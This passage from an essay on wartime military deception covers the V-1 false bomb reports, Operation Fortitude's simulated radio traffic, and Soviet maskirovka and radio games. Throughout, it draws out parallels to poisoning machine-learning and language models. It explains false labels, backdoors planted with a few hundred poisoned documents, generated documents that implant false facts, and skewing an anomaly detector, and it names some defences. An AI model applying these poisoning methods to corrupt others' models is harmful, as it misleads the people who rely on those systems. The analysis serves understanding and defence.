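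The error can also grow from one correction to the next. If the Germans keep correcting and the false reports always show an overshoot of b, the true error settles at −pb/(1 − p). In the example, that is one mile short if 25% of the reports are false and nine miles short if 75% are. Honest reports eventually stop the drift because they show a larger shortfall as the bombs fall farther short of the target. If every report is false, nothing stops the drift, and the Germans shorten the range by another three miles each time. The officer who blamed the radio bearings in effect discarded the honest reports and set p to 1.

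The British also had to allow for Ostro, a German source outside their control. His reports on the bombs were almost entirely false, but the Germans believed him. The British plotted his reports and chose their own so that the combined average was the one they wanted. For instance, if ten reports from Ostro put the bombs three miles short, and the British wanted thirty reports to average one mile too far, their own twenty had to average three miles too far. They could do this only because they knew what Ostro was saying. Cinà and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has complete knowledge of the system, including its training data, and note that this is often unrealistic. An attacker with less knowledge can collect similar data, train a substitute model and use it to prepare the attack. An army trying to deceive a collector's model would usually have to rely on such a substitute.

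Using the median does not help if the agents deceive only by leaving out impacts. Suppose that ten bombs miss by −9, −7, −6, −5, −4, −2, −1, 0, +1 and +3 miles. Both the average and the median are −3. If the agents report only the last five, the average becomes +0.2 and the median 0, even though every report is accurate. The Germans might have noticed that half the bombs were missing from the reports, but they expected to lose many. British defences destroyed 3,986 of the 10,386 V-1s launched against the country, and fewer than a quarter of those launched reached London.

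### Who supplies the label

This is the wartime deception closest to data poisoning, because the Germans were training something. Each launch gave them an example, with the range they had set as the input and the place where the bomb fell as the label. They then moved the setting against the average error, which is what a training program does to a model's parameters:

setting(new) = setting(old) − η · (average reported error)

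Here η is 1, which assumes the Germans correct the whole error at once. Garbo's message about Calais had to persuade an officer to accept a conclusion, but the bomb reports only had to supply wrong numbers to officers who were already correcting their aim.

False labels are dangerous for a similar reason when the model has to choose between two answers. The more confident the model is in the right answer, the harder a false label pushes against it. In the earlier example of attack forecasts, each training step changes the model's score for "attack" in proportion to y − q, where y is the label (1 or 0) and q is the model's probability of an attack. If an attack did follow and the model had given it a probability of 0.9, the correct label raises the score in proportion to 0.1, while a false label lowers it in proportion to 0.9, nine times as much.

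The Germans knew the settings of their own weapons and asked the agents in London for the labels, the reports of where the weapons fell. A person whose telephone is tapped is in the opposite position. He supplies the message, and the collector attaches the label, using an analyst's judgement or what happens next. The speaker can choose which words the collector's model sees, but if the label is correct, training still moves the model towards the right answer for those words. He can mislead it more easily if he also influences the label, which he might do in several ways.

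The collector may take the label from what the speaker says about himself. To train a program that guesses a caller's home town from his accent, for example, it could search the transcripts for people who mention where they live. This is cheap, and Cinà and colleagues note that the cost of labelling drives organisations to use data from sources they cannot trust. If a caller who knows about the tap names a false town, his voice enters the training data with the wrong label. Few callers would bother, and the collector could compare their claims with the location of the telephone, but the callers who interest it most also have the most reason to lie.

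A collector may use one intercepted message to label another. If it marks a supply request as "attack" only when later radio traffic mentions fighting, an army that stages the request can stage the later traffic too. The Germans made the same mistake when they relied on people in the target area to report where the V-weapons fell. A collector knows directly when its own troops are attacked, but it may have to rely on the enemy's traffic to learn that a division has moved or that a factory has stopped work.

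A collector short of analysts might also let an older program do the labelling. Unit 8200 already had smaller models that sorted calls, though no published account says that it trained its large model on their labels. If a collector did train a model this way, a speaker who had worked out which words the older program flagged as suspicious could use or avoid them to control how his calls were labelled.

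On the open web, people often supply examples and labels together. Cinà and colleagues mention extremists who submitted pictures of wheeled ovens tagged as Jewish baby strollers to corrupt Google's image search. Intercepted photographs might also come with captions, but tapped conversations usually don't.

An army can also make a misleading label true. In the earlier example, the army staged requests for bridging equipment and did not attack afterward, so "routine" was the correct label and checking it would reveal nothing wrong. But the army has to hold off attacking after each staged request, and to benefit from the deception it must later attack after a request that looks like the others.

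A language model takes its labels from the speaker's own words, so the speaker controls them completely. But when the model trains on a false claim about a division, it learns that people on that net make the claim. That is an accurate record of what they say, and it harms the collector only when somebody asks the model where the division is.

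## Simulating an army by radio: Operation Fortitude

A division uses radio to request supplies, report to its corps and test its sets, and an enemy can learn a good deal from who transmits, where, when and how much, even without reading the messages. Signals officers call this kind of inference traffic analysis. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies exploited it by sending radio traffic for units that did not exist or were somewhere else. This was part of Operation Fortitude, the deception about where the Allies would land in 1944. Fortitude South suggested a landing in the Pas de Calais, and Fortitude North suggested one in Norway.

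### What German listeners could work out

Albert Praun writes in *German Radio Intelligence* that about 12,000 German army signal troops were intercepting enemy radio towards the end of the war. Praun, who became the army's chief signals officer in 1944, wrote the account for the US Army after the war. He had good reason to present his service well, but his examples show in detail how its listeners worked.

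In July 1940, while planning to invade Britain, the Germans heard almost nothing from the British field army. Once its divisions began to train, the Germans took bearings on the divisions' signals and found four training areas. Each British net, a group of stations working together, kept to one frequency, and the pattern of its call signs showed which station was in charge. Operators also began to mention places and units in plain language, such as a "Wells-on-Sea brigade" in Norfolk. From these clues the Germans listed the field army down to its battalions before they could solve any coded messages.

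The British were so careless that the Germans at first suspected a trick. They dropped the suspicion when the contents of later messages agreed with their list. This was a weak check, because anyone who staged the earlier messages could also have staged the later ones.

Small details helped German radio intelligence track Allied units. In 1944 an American airborne division disappeared from southern Italy, and about three weeks later a new radio net in England mentioned a search for a soldier whom a girl in the United States was suing over paternity. The soldier's shipment number matched the missing division's code. When Praun's listeners reported that the division might have moved, the operations staff joked that it must have travelled by submarine, but further traffic soon confirmed the move. In Italy the Germans noticed that divisions about to attack received an extra air liaison officer,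 whose radio net was easy to intercept, and used this to predict attacks.

The German air force did similar work. *TicomI 109*, a report by one of its signals officers, describes how listeners heard strong units of RAF Fighter Command and some bombers taking part in British army exercises. They concluded that these aircraft would support the army in an invasion.

If listeners recognise a division by its habits, a deceiver can simulate a nonexistent division by imitating those habits. Rommel did this in North Africa, using a few radio stations to simulate large forces far to the south in the desert. According to Praun, the British repeatedly sent tanks and guns to meet these forces, and once sent an entire armoured division.

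### The First US Army Group on the air

For Fortitude South the Allies built up the First US Army Group, or FUSAG. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Quicksilver II* describes it as a small unit that pretended to have more than a million men in south-east England. Its supposed commander was General George Patton, whom the Germans rated highly. Donovan (2002), in *Strategic Deception*, lists two armies in FUSAG, with four corps and eleven divisions. Many of these formations were real, but the Allies lied about where they were and what they were going to do. According to English Heritage's *D-Day Deception*, many of the units supposedly in FUSAG were never in the south-east, and most moved to the coast further west, ready to sail for Normandy. After the landings the planners filled gaps with invented units, such as the Fourteenth US Army.

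The radio part of the plan was code-named Quicksilver II, and Tavares dates FUSAG's first messages to 24 April 1944. A British unit, the 5th Wireless Group, had a truck that could send six different signals at once, enough to simulate a division. Its men studied a real landing exercise, wrote a script based on it, recorded themselves acting it out and broadcast the recording. Ricklefs writes in *Fortitude South* that many of the men did not know how to produce messages that would sound familiar to the Germans, so they first recorded genuine exercises on magnetic wire and used them as models.

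The American 3103rd Signal Service Battalion transmitted live, with 17 radio teams at 13 sites in the south-east. It could imitate any American unit of divisional size or larger, and it sent an average of 230 false messages a day, about 14 per team.

Some messages were in plain speech and others in cipher, often one the Germans could easily break. Using only plain speech would have seemed too careless to believe, and a strong cipher throughout would have revealed only the pattern of the traffic. An easy cipher let the Germans discover the story for themselves. The scripts covered readiness and movements, but also shortages, emergency leave and mistakes in soldiers' pay. Military police nets reported drunken soldiers in coastal towns and large convoys at night. In the tunnels under Dover Castle, signallers worked eight-hour shifts around the clock, sending coded dummy messages whose contents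 they did not know.

*Operation Fortitude?*, an online note about the papers of Britain's Special Duties organisation, describes a schedule that alternated busy radio traffic with silence, so that a unit would seem to be present and then to leave. A similar schedule in Kent would presumably have suggested that the unit had arrived there. The Allies also used radio to hide real departures. When a unit was ready to move to its port, it stopped transmitting, and a small team kept sending messages in its name from the old location.

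Allied bombers left some German intercept stations alone so that somebody would hear all this.

### An army in Scotland

Fortitude North relied more heavily on radio because German aircraft could seldom photograph Scotland. Colonel R. M. MacLeod set up the headquarters of a British Fourth Army in Edinburgh Castle under General Andrew Thorne, whom German officers remembered as a military attaché in Berlin. The army grew to more than 250,000 men on paper. Its British II Corps was invented but contained a real division and a real brigade as well as an invented division. Its American XV Corps was real but was preparing to go to Normandy. The first stations began transmitting on 22 March 1944, and the whole network was active by 6 April. The navy simulated radio traffic for two imaginary assault forces of more than 35 ships each.

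British planners thought German direction finding could locate a headquarters to within five miles in a few hours. Three days after MacLeod's stations began transmitting, a single German fighter strafed Edinburgh Castle. Donovan leaves open whether this was a coincidence. The attack is weak evidence that the Germans had found an army headquarters, since they would probably have sent more than one aircraft.

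The Germans may hardly have been listening. Tavares, citing the historian David Kahn, writes that the German army's radio reconnaissance units in Norway had moved to Finland to work against the Soviet Union. Praun mentions a fixed intercept station at Bergen that covered Britain from 1942, so the Germans may still have been able to intercept some signals in the north, but he does not say what the station heard from Scotland in 1944. A German map drawn 24 days before the landings showed a concentration of troops around Glasgow, but we cannot tell from it whether that information came from radio, because the double agents were reporting the same army.

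Donovan calls Fortitude North a complete success and credits it with tying up 27 German divisions in Norway and Denmark, though Hitler's long-standing fear of an invasion there might have kept them in place anyway.

### What reached the German files

The Germans greatly overestimated the Allied forces in Britain. Tavares gives the following numbers of divisions from the German order of battle, the list of enemy units with their strength and positions.

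| | German estimate | True number | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1944 | 55 | 37 | 18 (49%) |
| May 1944 | 79 | 52 | 27 (52%) |

The error grew by nine divisions between January and May, but hardly changed as a share of the true number. Half as many divisions again were already on the German list before the Fourth Army or FUSAG had sent a single message. Agents and earlier deceptions must therefore have done much of the work, though the new traffic may have helped to keep the error from shrinking. (Tavares also gives a German estimate of up to 90 divisions against 44 real ones. The lower true figure probably counts only divisions available for the invasion.)

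Praun was proud that his listeners had identified about 95% of the units that landed in Normandy before those units left Britain. This shows that they missed few real units, but not how many false ones they accepted. If they had found the same share of all 52 real divisions in May, about 49 of the 79 divisions on their list would have been real and 30 false. He also writes that "No radio deceptions were recognized", as part of his evidence that the traffic before the landings looked normal. This could mean either that the Germans believed the false traffic or that they never received it.

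Roger Hesketh, who directed the work with double agents at Allied headquarters, completed a secret history of Fortitude in 1949. He credited the success mainly to a handful of agents. He was judging his own section's work, but he used captured German records as well as Allied ones. Tavares quotes a similar postwar British judgement, that the German picture of the invasion armies came "almost entirely" from Garbo, Brutus and their associates. Brutus was a Polish air force officer who pretended to be a liaison officer at FUSAG's headquarters. The note on the Special Duties papers also reports that postwar studies found no evidence that the Germans had noticed the false radio traffic.

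In a passage that Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes, he marvelled that the Germans "could have been so fatally misled on such slender evidence". He reasoned that strategic deception concerns places an enemy can seldom enter, where it easily exaggerates dangers and too readily accepts whatever information it gets.

German files may make the radio plan look less useful than it was, because they record what convinced an officer but not what failed to alarm him. If an army group of a million men had never transmitted, he might have doubted Garbo. But the Germans were used to Allied units keeping silent before an attack, and Praun mentions a British armoured division in the desert that did so for several weeks. The radio plan was probably worth the modest effort as a precaution, even though the evidence that it persuaded anyone is poor.

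### How much the deception mattered in Normandy

The historian Michael Howard, quoted in Liberation Trilogy's *A Bodyguard of Lies*, called Fortitude "perhaps the most complex and successful deception operation" in the history of war. Mary Kathryn Barbier argues in *D-Day deception* (2009) that other factors contributed at least as much to the Allied victory, and that the landings could have succeeded without the deception.

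The positions of the German tanks support some of this doubt. According to *German intelligence on operation Overlord* (2012), an article based largely on archive documents, three of the four operational armoured divisions in the west were close to Normandy and only one was near Calais. In May the Germans also sent an airborne infantry division and several smaller units, more than 14,000 men in all, to the Cotentin peninsula, at the western end of the landing area. Donovan writes that Hitler refused Rommel's request to move the same three armoured divisions forward. Both accounts can be true, since a division could be near Normandy but farther from the beaches than Rommel wanted.

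Real Allied traffic may explain some of these moves. German listeners followed the RAF's tactical squadrons to airfields around Portsmouth and Reading in April and May, and found the American Ninth Air Force mostly in southern England, with a smaller group in the south-east. They located practice traffic between ships and air support parties off Plymouth and Southampton. They also read 1,119 American army messages in those two months. But Jodl said after the war that signals intelligence had given little definite information about the invasion. The article does not establish which source persuaded the Germans to reinforce Normandy.

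Before the landings, Fortitude South was meant to make the Germans expect the main attack at Calais. After 6 June, it was meant to make them believe that the main attack was still to come there. The first aim had partly failed by late May, since Hitler told the Japanese ambassador on the 27th that a major assault would come in Normandy or Brittany. But he added that the main invasion would probably follow at Calais, and on 8 July he still thought a second landing probable.

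The article's author, replying to a reader, accepted that fear of this landing kept five infantry divisions away from Normandy. Two were refitting or re-forming, and the other three had 28,363 men in total. Tavares counts seven divisions that could have attacked. The dispute is therefore about how much difference those divisions would have made. The Allies might well have won without the deception, but more slowly and with heavier losses.

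### Software that learns from traffic

Radio traffic could support what Garbo told German officers. A collector that analyses its intercepts with software and has no trusted agent must rely much more on the traffic. It might train a model to recognise the type of unit sending from how many messages each net sends every day, at what hours, from how many stations and from which directions. Even if the training data are genuine, a deceiver who copies a real division's traffic closely enough can make the model identify a fake unit as a division. Researchers call this evasion. The deception becomes poisoning when the staged traffic enters the training data.

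The effect on the model depends on how the collector labels the traffic. If the collector relies on its own order of battle, it labels the imaginary division as real, and the model learns that recordings broadcast from a truck are what a division sounds like, which makes the next imitation easier. The collector could instead wait for prisoners or captured papers to identify each unit, but an imaginary division produces neither, so its traffic would get no label. The model would not learn from the false example, but it would also get no practice in recognising fakes. Once the collector uncovers one imaginary army, it can label all of that army's archived traffic as false and train a detector on it.

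A model can also treat repeated signals as independent confirmation. Suppose a collector thinks the odds are one to four that a division is in Kent, and that a day of busy traffic there is twice as likely if it is. Ten such days, treated as independent evidence, multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, to 256 to one. But if all ten days come from one script, they amount to a single piece of evidence, and the odds rise only to one to two. An officer might suspect a script if the traffic seemed too regular, but a model needs training examples in which heavy traffic turned out to be false. Without them, it has no basis for discounting the repetition.

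A deceiver can mislead some programs without influencing any labels. In March 1944 the practice traffic that the German air force had monitored for years suddenly stopped, and its listeners took this as a sign that operations were near. A program that had learned a net's normal volume could raise the same alarm. Suppose a net sends an average of 230 messages a day, with a standard deviation of 30, and the program raises an alarm when traffic falls more than three standard deviations below the average. The army then keeps the net silent on some of the 60 days from which the program learns.

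| Silent days out of 60 | Average learned | Standard deviation learned | Alarm below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 | 30 | 140 messages |
| 3 | 219 | 58 | 44 messages |
| 6 | 207 | 75 | never |

After six silent days, silence no longer raises an alarm. The army can then go silent before a real attack, as the Allies did in June 1944. This is close to indiscriminate poisoning, but testing the program on ordinary days would not reveal the poisoning, because the program still raises no false alarms. The collector could protect itself by using the median, which here would fall only to about 226, and a measure of spread that a few extreme days do not affect. It could also keep a list of silences and check what followed each one.

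A deceiver can make his messages a larger share of a language model's training data by deliberately using weak ciphers. Suppose an army sends 20,000 genuine messages, of which the collector can read 5%, and 2,000 staged ones, of which it can read half. Staged messages make up 9% of the traffic but 50% of the readable text. A collector that trained a model only on the readable text would train it mostly on messages from careless or deceptive senders.

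Software can also turn a transmission into a picture of frequency against time and classify it much as the Dutch researchers classified vehicles. Their poisoning results are only a rough guide to what would happen with radio signals, because they chose the false labels themselves.

### Cheap messages and real places

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. The 3103rd Signal Service Battalion, at its average rate, sent that many messages in a little over a day. It would have needed almost six months to match the roughly 40,000 documents that a language model wrote for each false fact Slocum and colleagues planted. Writing convincing routine messages took trained men and recorded exercises in 1944, but software can now do most of that work.

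Sending the documents is harder. A document of 500 tokens is roughly 375 words, which would take a Morse operator about 19 minutes to send at 20 words a minute. Seventeen teams would need a month of continuous transmission to send 40,000 of them. Modern digital radios are far faster, but a division that sends ten times as much as its neighbours attracts attention, so the deceiver still can't send much more than a real division would. Within that limit, generated text mainly gives him variety, because he no longer has to repeat a few scripts. Variety helped when Slocum and colleagues planted their false facts.

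If one operator speaks for several units, a collector that compares voices can detect the deception. Generated speech can avoid this by giving each imaginary officer his own voice. But if one program produces all the voices, they may share small faults, and a collector that discovers one false speaker could use those faults to find the others in its recordings.

Neither helps much if the collector cannot read or hear the messages. Modern armies encrypt most of their traffic, and a listener without the key learns only the times, lengths, frequencies and positions of transmissions. The deceiver then has to imitate the pattern of traffic but can fill the messages with random characters.

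A deceiver's transmitters must also be in the right places. A two-degree error puts a direction finder off by only about five miles at a range of 150 miles. Dover and Portsmouth are more than a hundred miles apart, so the Allies could not have sent FUSAG's messages from Hampshire. That is why the American battalion worked from 13 sites. More precise bearings could reveal that six stations supposedly miles apart were all transmitting from one truck. Each transmitter's signal also has slight irregularities, which a model could learn to recognise even when the call signs change.

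An enemy can also check radio traffic against what is visible on the ground. The Allies made dummy landing craft from scaffolding, wood, canvas and old oil drums. They also built fake airfields, but according to Ricklefs, German pilots discovered and avoided nearly all of them. Allied fighters kept most German aircraft away in 1944, but no army can keep commercial satellites away, so an imaginary division of 15,000 men would now need vehicles, tracks and camps that look right from above, by day and by night. A model trained on both images and radio traffic could routinely compare the two, though it would learn the wrong relationship if its training data had included the deceiver's dummies and transmissions together from the start.

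Controlling what the enemy sees creates a pattern that the enemy can notice. According to Donovan, Rommel noticed that the Allies sometimes let German reconnaissance aircraft fly over south-east England but fiercely drove them off when they approached the south, and in late May he concluded that the Allies would land in Normandy. A program could have found the same difference in a list of where German aircraft had been shot down.

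## Radio silence and false displays: Soviet maskirovka

For Fortitude the Allies mostly had to fake an army. The Red Army also faked units, but hiding real ones was harder, because it could not open an offensive without first bringing up hundreds of thousands of men with their tanks and guns. The Soviets called this work maskirovka, which means masking. According to Pirnie (1985), in *Soviet Deception Operations during World War II*, the Red Army's 1939 regulations divided it into four parts. Concealment hides real units. Simulation shows units that do not exist, for example with dummy tanks or false radio traffic. Misinformation spreads false statements. Demonstrations and feints use real troops to threaten or attack in the wrong place.

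As Armstrong (1988) points out in *Soviet Operational Deception*, maskirovka also covers keeping plans secret, which Western armies usually treat as a separate subject. A Soviet commander was supposed to decide what the enemy would see at the same time as he decided where to attack, and in 1943 new regulations made maskirovka a responsibility of command.

By late in the war, units chosen for an attack stopped transmitting and moved only at night. A few radio stations stayed behind to keep up the traffic of the units that had left, and dummy tanks replaced the real ones. Elsewhere along the front, other troops prepared noisily for an attack that would come later or not at all.

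Orders still had to reach the silent units. The National Interest's *Operation Bagration* describes how the Soviets sent them by courier in 1944 to limit radio traffic. Phil Zimmer, a military history journalist, adds that only couriers carried the cipher keys and that most units changed their codes every 24 hours. Listeners can learn when and where an enciphered radio message was sent even if they can't read it, but they can't learn this about a letter carried by courier. Couriers take hours to deliver a message, so they suit the weeks before an attack better than the attack itself.

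By then the Germans relied mainly on radio intercepts, aerial photographs and agents in territory they had once occupied. The Soviets made it hard for the agents to avoid detection. Zimmer, drawing on the former CIA officer Robert Stephan, writes that a Soviet soldier had to carry between five and ten documents, some held together with staples made of a rusting wire that forgers outside the country could not get. A German agent dressed as a Soviet officer might give himself away by the buttons on his underwear. The Germans were pleased if more than a tenth of their agents completed their assignments.

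### From Yukhnov to the Dnieper

The Red Army was slow to learn these techniques. In the first year and a half of the war it rarely went beyond camouflage, and its careless use of radio gave much away. General Georgy Zhukov tried something more ambitious in July 1942. He commanded the Western Front (a Soviet "front" was an army group) and was preparing to attack towards Rzhev and Vyazma, west of Moscow. He wanted the Germans to expect the attack further south, at Yukhnov.

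Two special staffs set up the false concentration with four camouflage companies, three rifle companies and more than 800 dummies. Allyn Vannoy, a military historian, writes that they pretended to unload troops at a railhead and sent false messages between the Front's headquarters and its imaginary armies. The real force gathered at night in thick forest. German aircraft bombed the railheads and the dummies more heavily, and the Germans moved three panzer divisions and a motorised division to Yukhnov.

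Vannoy says the offensive then advanced 25 miles in two days, while Pirnie says it made only slow progress. Both may be right if the attack began quickly and then stalled. The deception put four German divisions in the wrong place, which was as much as Zhukov could reasonably expect, but their absence did not guarantee a breakthrough.

In the autumn the Soviets prepared to surround the German Sixth Army at Stalingrad by attacking the weaker Romanian armies on its flanks. The open steppe offered little cover. Two of the Fronts had only one main railway each, and the Germans were watching both lines. The staffs delayed the trains as long as they could and then ran them close together, all in one direction. They disguised an ammunition depot as a village. One Front built 22 bridges across the Don, five of them dummies to draw German fire. Army newspapers printed articles about defence.

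The 5th Tank Army, a main part of the striking force, assembled 30 to 60 kilometres behind the line and banned all radio traffic. In one of its corps, only the brigade commanders and a few staff officers knew the plan, and the troops learned their task on the eve of the attack.

German airmen nevertheless spotted new units and began regularly bombing the river crossings on 10 November. But Foreign Armies East, the German army's intelligence branch for the Eastern Front, had predicted on 6 November that the main Soviet attack would be against Army Group Centre, hundreds of miles to the north-west. On 12 November it thought limited operations against the Romanians were likely. Kurt Zeitzler, chief of the German general staff, claimed that month that the Russians had no reserves worth mentioning. On 19 November the Soviets attacked with, by Vannoy's count, a million men, 1,000 tanks and 14,000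 guns.

Vannoy also writes that the Soviets moved this force without alerting the Germans, but the bombing of the crossings contradicts this. The Germans knew something was coming but misjudged its size. Vannoy's broader conclusion fits the evidence better. Soviet planners found it almost impossible to hide that they would attack, but it was enough to hide the scale or the place, or to mislead the Germans about the date by a few days.

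The clearest example of the method comes from October 1943. The Soviets had twice failed to break out of a bridgehead on the Dnieper south of Kiev, and decided to try from another one north of the city. The 3rd Guards Tank Army, with more than 300 tanks and self-propelled guns, had to withdraw across the river, drive 200 kilometres along the front and cross back. It left wrecked and dummy tanks in its old positions, where its command posts kept sending routine messages.

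On 30 October the leading units of the Third Guards Tank Army were already north of Kiev, but the German Eighth Army's map still showed it in the southern bridgehead. From 31 October to 6 November the Eighth Army placed it just outside that bridgehead, on the east bank. The Fourth Panzer Army's map of 3 November showed it opposite the northern bridgehead but still on the east bank. Armstrong estimates that German intelligence was tracking it about four days late. The Soviets attacked at the beginning of November and quickly overwhelmed the defenders.

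### Bagration

By the spring of 1944 the Soviets planned to make their main summer attack, Operation Bagration, against Army Group Centre in Belorussia. The Germans expected the next major offensive in Ukraine, where the Red Army had won its winter victories and where, Armstrong suggests, the Germans themselves would have attacked. The National Interest's *How Russia's World War II Military Strategy of Deception Is Alive* describes the Soviet plan as simply exploiting that expectation, as the Allies did with the German expectation of a landing at Calais.

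On 3 May the Soviet General Staff ordered two Fronts, one far to the north and one far to the south, to simulate large concentrations. The southern Front had to display eight or nine divisions near the Moldavian border from 5 to 15 June. It had to defend its dummy tanks with real anti-aircraft guns and fighter patrols, and photograph the display from the air to check what a German pilot would see.

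The most persuasive part of the display was the three real tank armies that the Soviets left opposite Lvov, in western Ukraine. Those armies did attack there in July, so the Germans were right to expect an offensive in Ukraine, but they misjudged which offensive would come first and which would be the heaviest.

The armies bound for Belorussia moved by night under radio silence. When the 5th Guards Tank Army left the south, its staff left radio operators behind with a script of messages, some deliberately in poor code. Pilots of newly arrived units were forbidden to fly over German lines. Anti-aircraft batteries were forbidden to fire en masse at a lone reconnaissance plane, because heavy fire would have revealed that there was something below worth protecting. In the sectors chosen for the assault, troops laid false minefields, as if they meant to stay on the defensive.

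On 20 May Hitler moved the LVI Panzer Corps, Army Group Centre's only mobile reserve, south to face the expected attack. According to Vannoy, the army group gave up 88 per cent of its tanks, half its tank destroyers and a third of its artillery. The table compares German estimates of Soviet forces with Vannoy's figures for three battles.

| | German estimate | Soviet strength |
|---|---|---|
| Stalingrad, November 1942 | No reserves worth mentioning | About 1,000,000 men and 1,000 tanks |
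| Kursk, June 1943 | 1,500 tanks | About 5,100 tanks |
| Opposite Army Group Centre, June 1944 | 3 tank corps | 8 tank and mechanised corps |

Before Bagration the Germans identified between 140 and 168 Soviet divisions on that part of the front, but they failed to find the tank formations. These units would decide how far the attack went, and they had the strictest orders to keep radio silence. Zimmer estimates that the Germans undercounted Soviet forces by about 1.2 million men in total.

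Officers closer to the front did better. In late May and early June, three of Army Group Centre's armies detected preparations opposite them and correctly predicted where most of the attacks would come. Foreign Armies East also had evidence of the preparations, but decided on 2 June that they were apparently a deception. A German who expected the main blow in Ukraine would naturally take any sign of an attack in Belorussia for a feint.

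The Soviets began their attacks between 22 and 24 June, but the German high command did not recognise until the 28th that they were heading for Minsk. Army Group Centre lost about 25 divisions. Estimates of the men lost range from 350,000 to 450,000.

Maskirovka was only one reason for the Soviet success. The Normandy landings had distracted the German high command, the German air force no longer had enough reconnaissance aircraft, and Soviet partisans cut railways that German reserves needed. The historian Earl Ziemke, whom Armstrong quotes, blamed an "almost hypnotic self-induced delusion" as well as Soviet deception. The Germans expected the offensive in the south partly because they were ready for it there.

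### When the display failed

In July 1944, Marshal Ivan Konev, who commanded the Front opposite Lvov, had to attack in a sector where the plan for Bagration had already drawn German attention. He could not hide the general direction of the attack, so he tried to mislead the Germans about where its weight would fall. He moved three tank armies north from his left flank and had two other armies pretend that the tanks were still gathering on the left.

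By this time the Red Army had a rough formula for simulating a division, which called for a real company, a real battery and ten real vehicles, together with about 100 dummy tanks and self-propelled guns, 28 to 30 dummy guns, 60 to 80 dummy vehicles and a dozen dummy field kitchens. On Konev's left, one army alone put out more than 450 dummy tanks. Some of them were unloaded from trains while loudspeakers played engine noise. When German aircraft flew over at night, soldiers spaced along a road switched on torches to imitate a column of vehicles. Officers in tank crews' uniforms went round the villages pretending to arrange billets.

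The radio deception began cautiously. The false stations made contact on 8 July, ran daily checks until the 11th and began to transmit only after the real attack had started on the 13th. On the 18th they sent messages made up of random five-digit groups that officers had put together, with a genuine-looking address and registration number supplied by cipher clerks. A German listener who could not break the real cipher would have had trouble telling these messages from real ones. But people are poor at inventing random numbers, so if the officers made up the groups in their heads, a statistical test might have shown the difference.

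The Soviets counted 68 German reconnaissance flights over the false assembly areas and about 2,900 shells fired at false targets, but the German high command's maps did not show the imaginary armies. Konev wrote in his memoirs that the deception, by which he meant the false display, had not fully succeeded. The concealment went much better, as the Germans failed to notice that whole armies had moved north. One of them did not appear on their maps in its new position until 17 July, four days into the offensive, and then with a question mark.

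The flights and shells prove that the Germans looked at the display, but not that they believed it. It may have helped even if they didn't, because German reconnaissance aircraft were scarce by 1944 and those photographing dummies on Konev's left were not available to search for tanks on his right.

Other displays failed for different reasons. Before Bagration, German agents apparently reported that the tanks standing in for the 5th Guards Tank Army were dummies. In December 1944 the Soviets staged an elaborate false concentration to cover an offensive from the Sandomierz bridgehead in Poland, but the Germans could see from the map that the bridgehead was the best place to attack from. Earlier in the war, the Soviets tried to mislead the Germans by scouting heavily in some sectors, but the Germans worked out from the pattern of scouting where the attack would come.

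The Germans also learned that when Soviet units went off the air, an offensive was probably close. From 1943, higher headquarters urged commanders to vary their methods. The stations left behind by a departing army solved this problem because they kept transmitting, so the Germans heard no suspicious silence.

### Monastery and Berezino

The Soviets also ran radio games, in which one side uses an agent's transmitter to deceive the service he supposedly works for. The British did this with Tate, and the Germans did it with captured Allied and Soviet agents. Operation Monastery, which lasted from 1941 to 1944, was one of the largest. Its central figure, Alexander Demyanov, was a Soviet agent whom the Germans thought they had recruited.

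His past made him believable as a monarchist. According to a Russian history of Soviet counterintelligence, his father had died of war wounds in 1915 and his mother was well known among the old nobility of Petersburg. The Polytechnic in Leningrad expelled him as "socially alien". In 1929 the security police arrested him over a planted pistol and recruited him the same year. Early in 1942 he crossed the German lines and claimed to speak for an underground group of monarchists. The Germans trained him as a spy and sent him back with a radio. They could have checked most of his life story without finding a lie, but he was working for Soviet security.

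Danilenko, a Russian legal scholar, says that disinformation from Monastery played a key role in the victories at Stalingrad and Kursk. Pavel Sudoplatov, who directed the operation, claimed in his memoirs that Demyanov warned the Germans of a real Soviet offensive near Rzhev in November 1942 to distract them from Stalingrad. If so, the Soviets gave away far more than minor secrets to make him credible. The claim fits the German estimate of 6 November, but the Germans had another reason to expect an attack on Army Group Centre, which had been fighting defensive battles all autumn. Sudoplatov was also writing about his own success half a century later.

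Operation Berezino, which grew out of Monastery, is better documented on the German side. In July 1944, after Bagration had broken through, the Soviets destroyed a surrounded German force near Minsk and captured its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Heinrich Scherhorn, with about 200 men. Norman Ridley, writing for the publisher Pen & Sword, says the Germans knew that such a group had been cut off and had some reason to think it was still holding out. In August the Soviets told them by radio that Scherhorn had rallied 1,800 men in the forest and was trying to reach German lines. According to Ridley, Stalin wanted the Germans to send agents to the rescue so that the Soviets could catch them.

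The first parachutists to arrive met Scherhorn himself, who was cooperating with his captors. They radioed home that everything was as he had said, and Soviet troops hidden nearby then arrested them. When the Germans asked about particular officers, the Soviets put the questions to those officers in captivity, much as MI5 needed its agent to answer the question about his grandmother's estate. The Soviets sometimes postponed supply drops by claiming that Soviet troops were approaching. The imaginary force grew to 2,500 men, including 884 wounded, who gave the Germans a reason to send medicine.

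A German intelligence officer once landed to meet Scherhorn, jumped out before the aircraft had stopped, and died when a propeller struck him. The crew flew home with his body. Had he lived, he might have seen enough to end the operation.

Zimmer, again citing Stephan, gives the German contribution over nine months:

| Sent by the Germans | |
|---|---|
| Flights | 39 |
| Radio sets | 13 |
| Packs of food, ammunition, medicine and money | 225 |
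| Cash | Over 2 million rubles |
| Agents and intelligence officers captured | 25 |

The Germans also promoted Scherhorn to colonel and awarded him the Knight's Cross. The Soviets committed 32 intelligence officers and more than 250 servicemen to the operation, so they did not clearly gain an advantage in manpower, though a trained German agent was hard to replace.

The supplies were modest too. If each man needed a kilogram of food a day, 2,500 men would have needed about 675 tonnes in nine months. If each of the 225 packs weighed 100 kilograms, the Germans sent 22.5 tonnes of supplies in total. They may have sent so little because they were short of aircraft and fuel, or because they doubted the story but felt unable to abandon men who might exist. Stephan favours the second explanation, that duty outweighed suspicion. In that case the Soviets only needed to convince the Germans that Scherhorn's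 force might be real.

### Two recent cases

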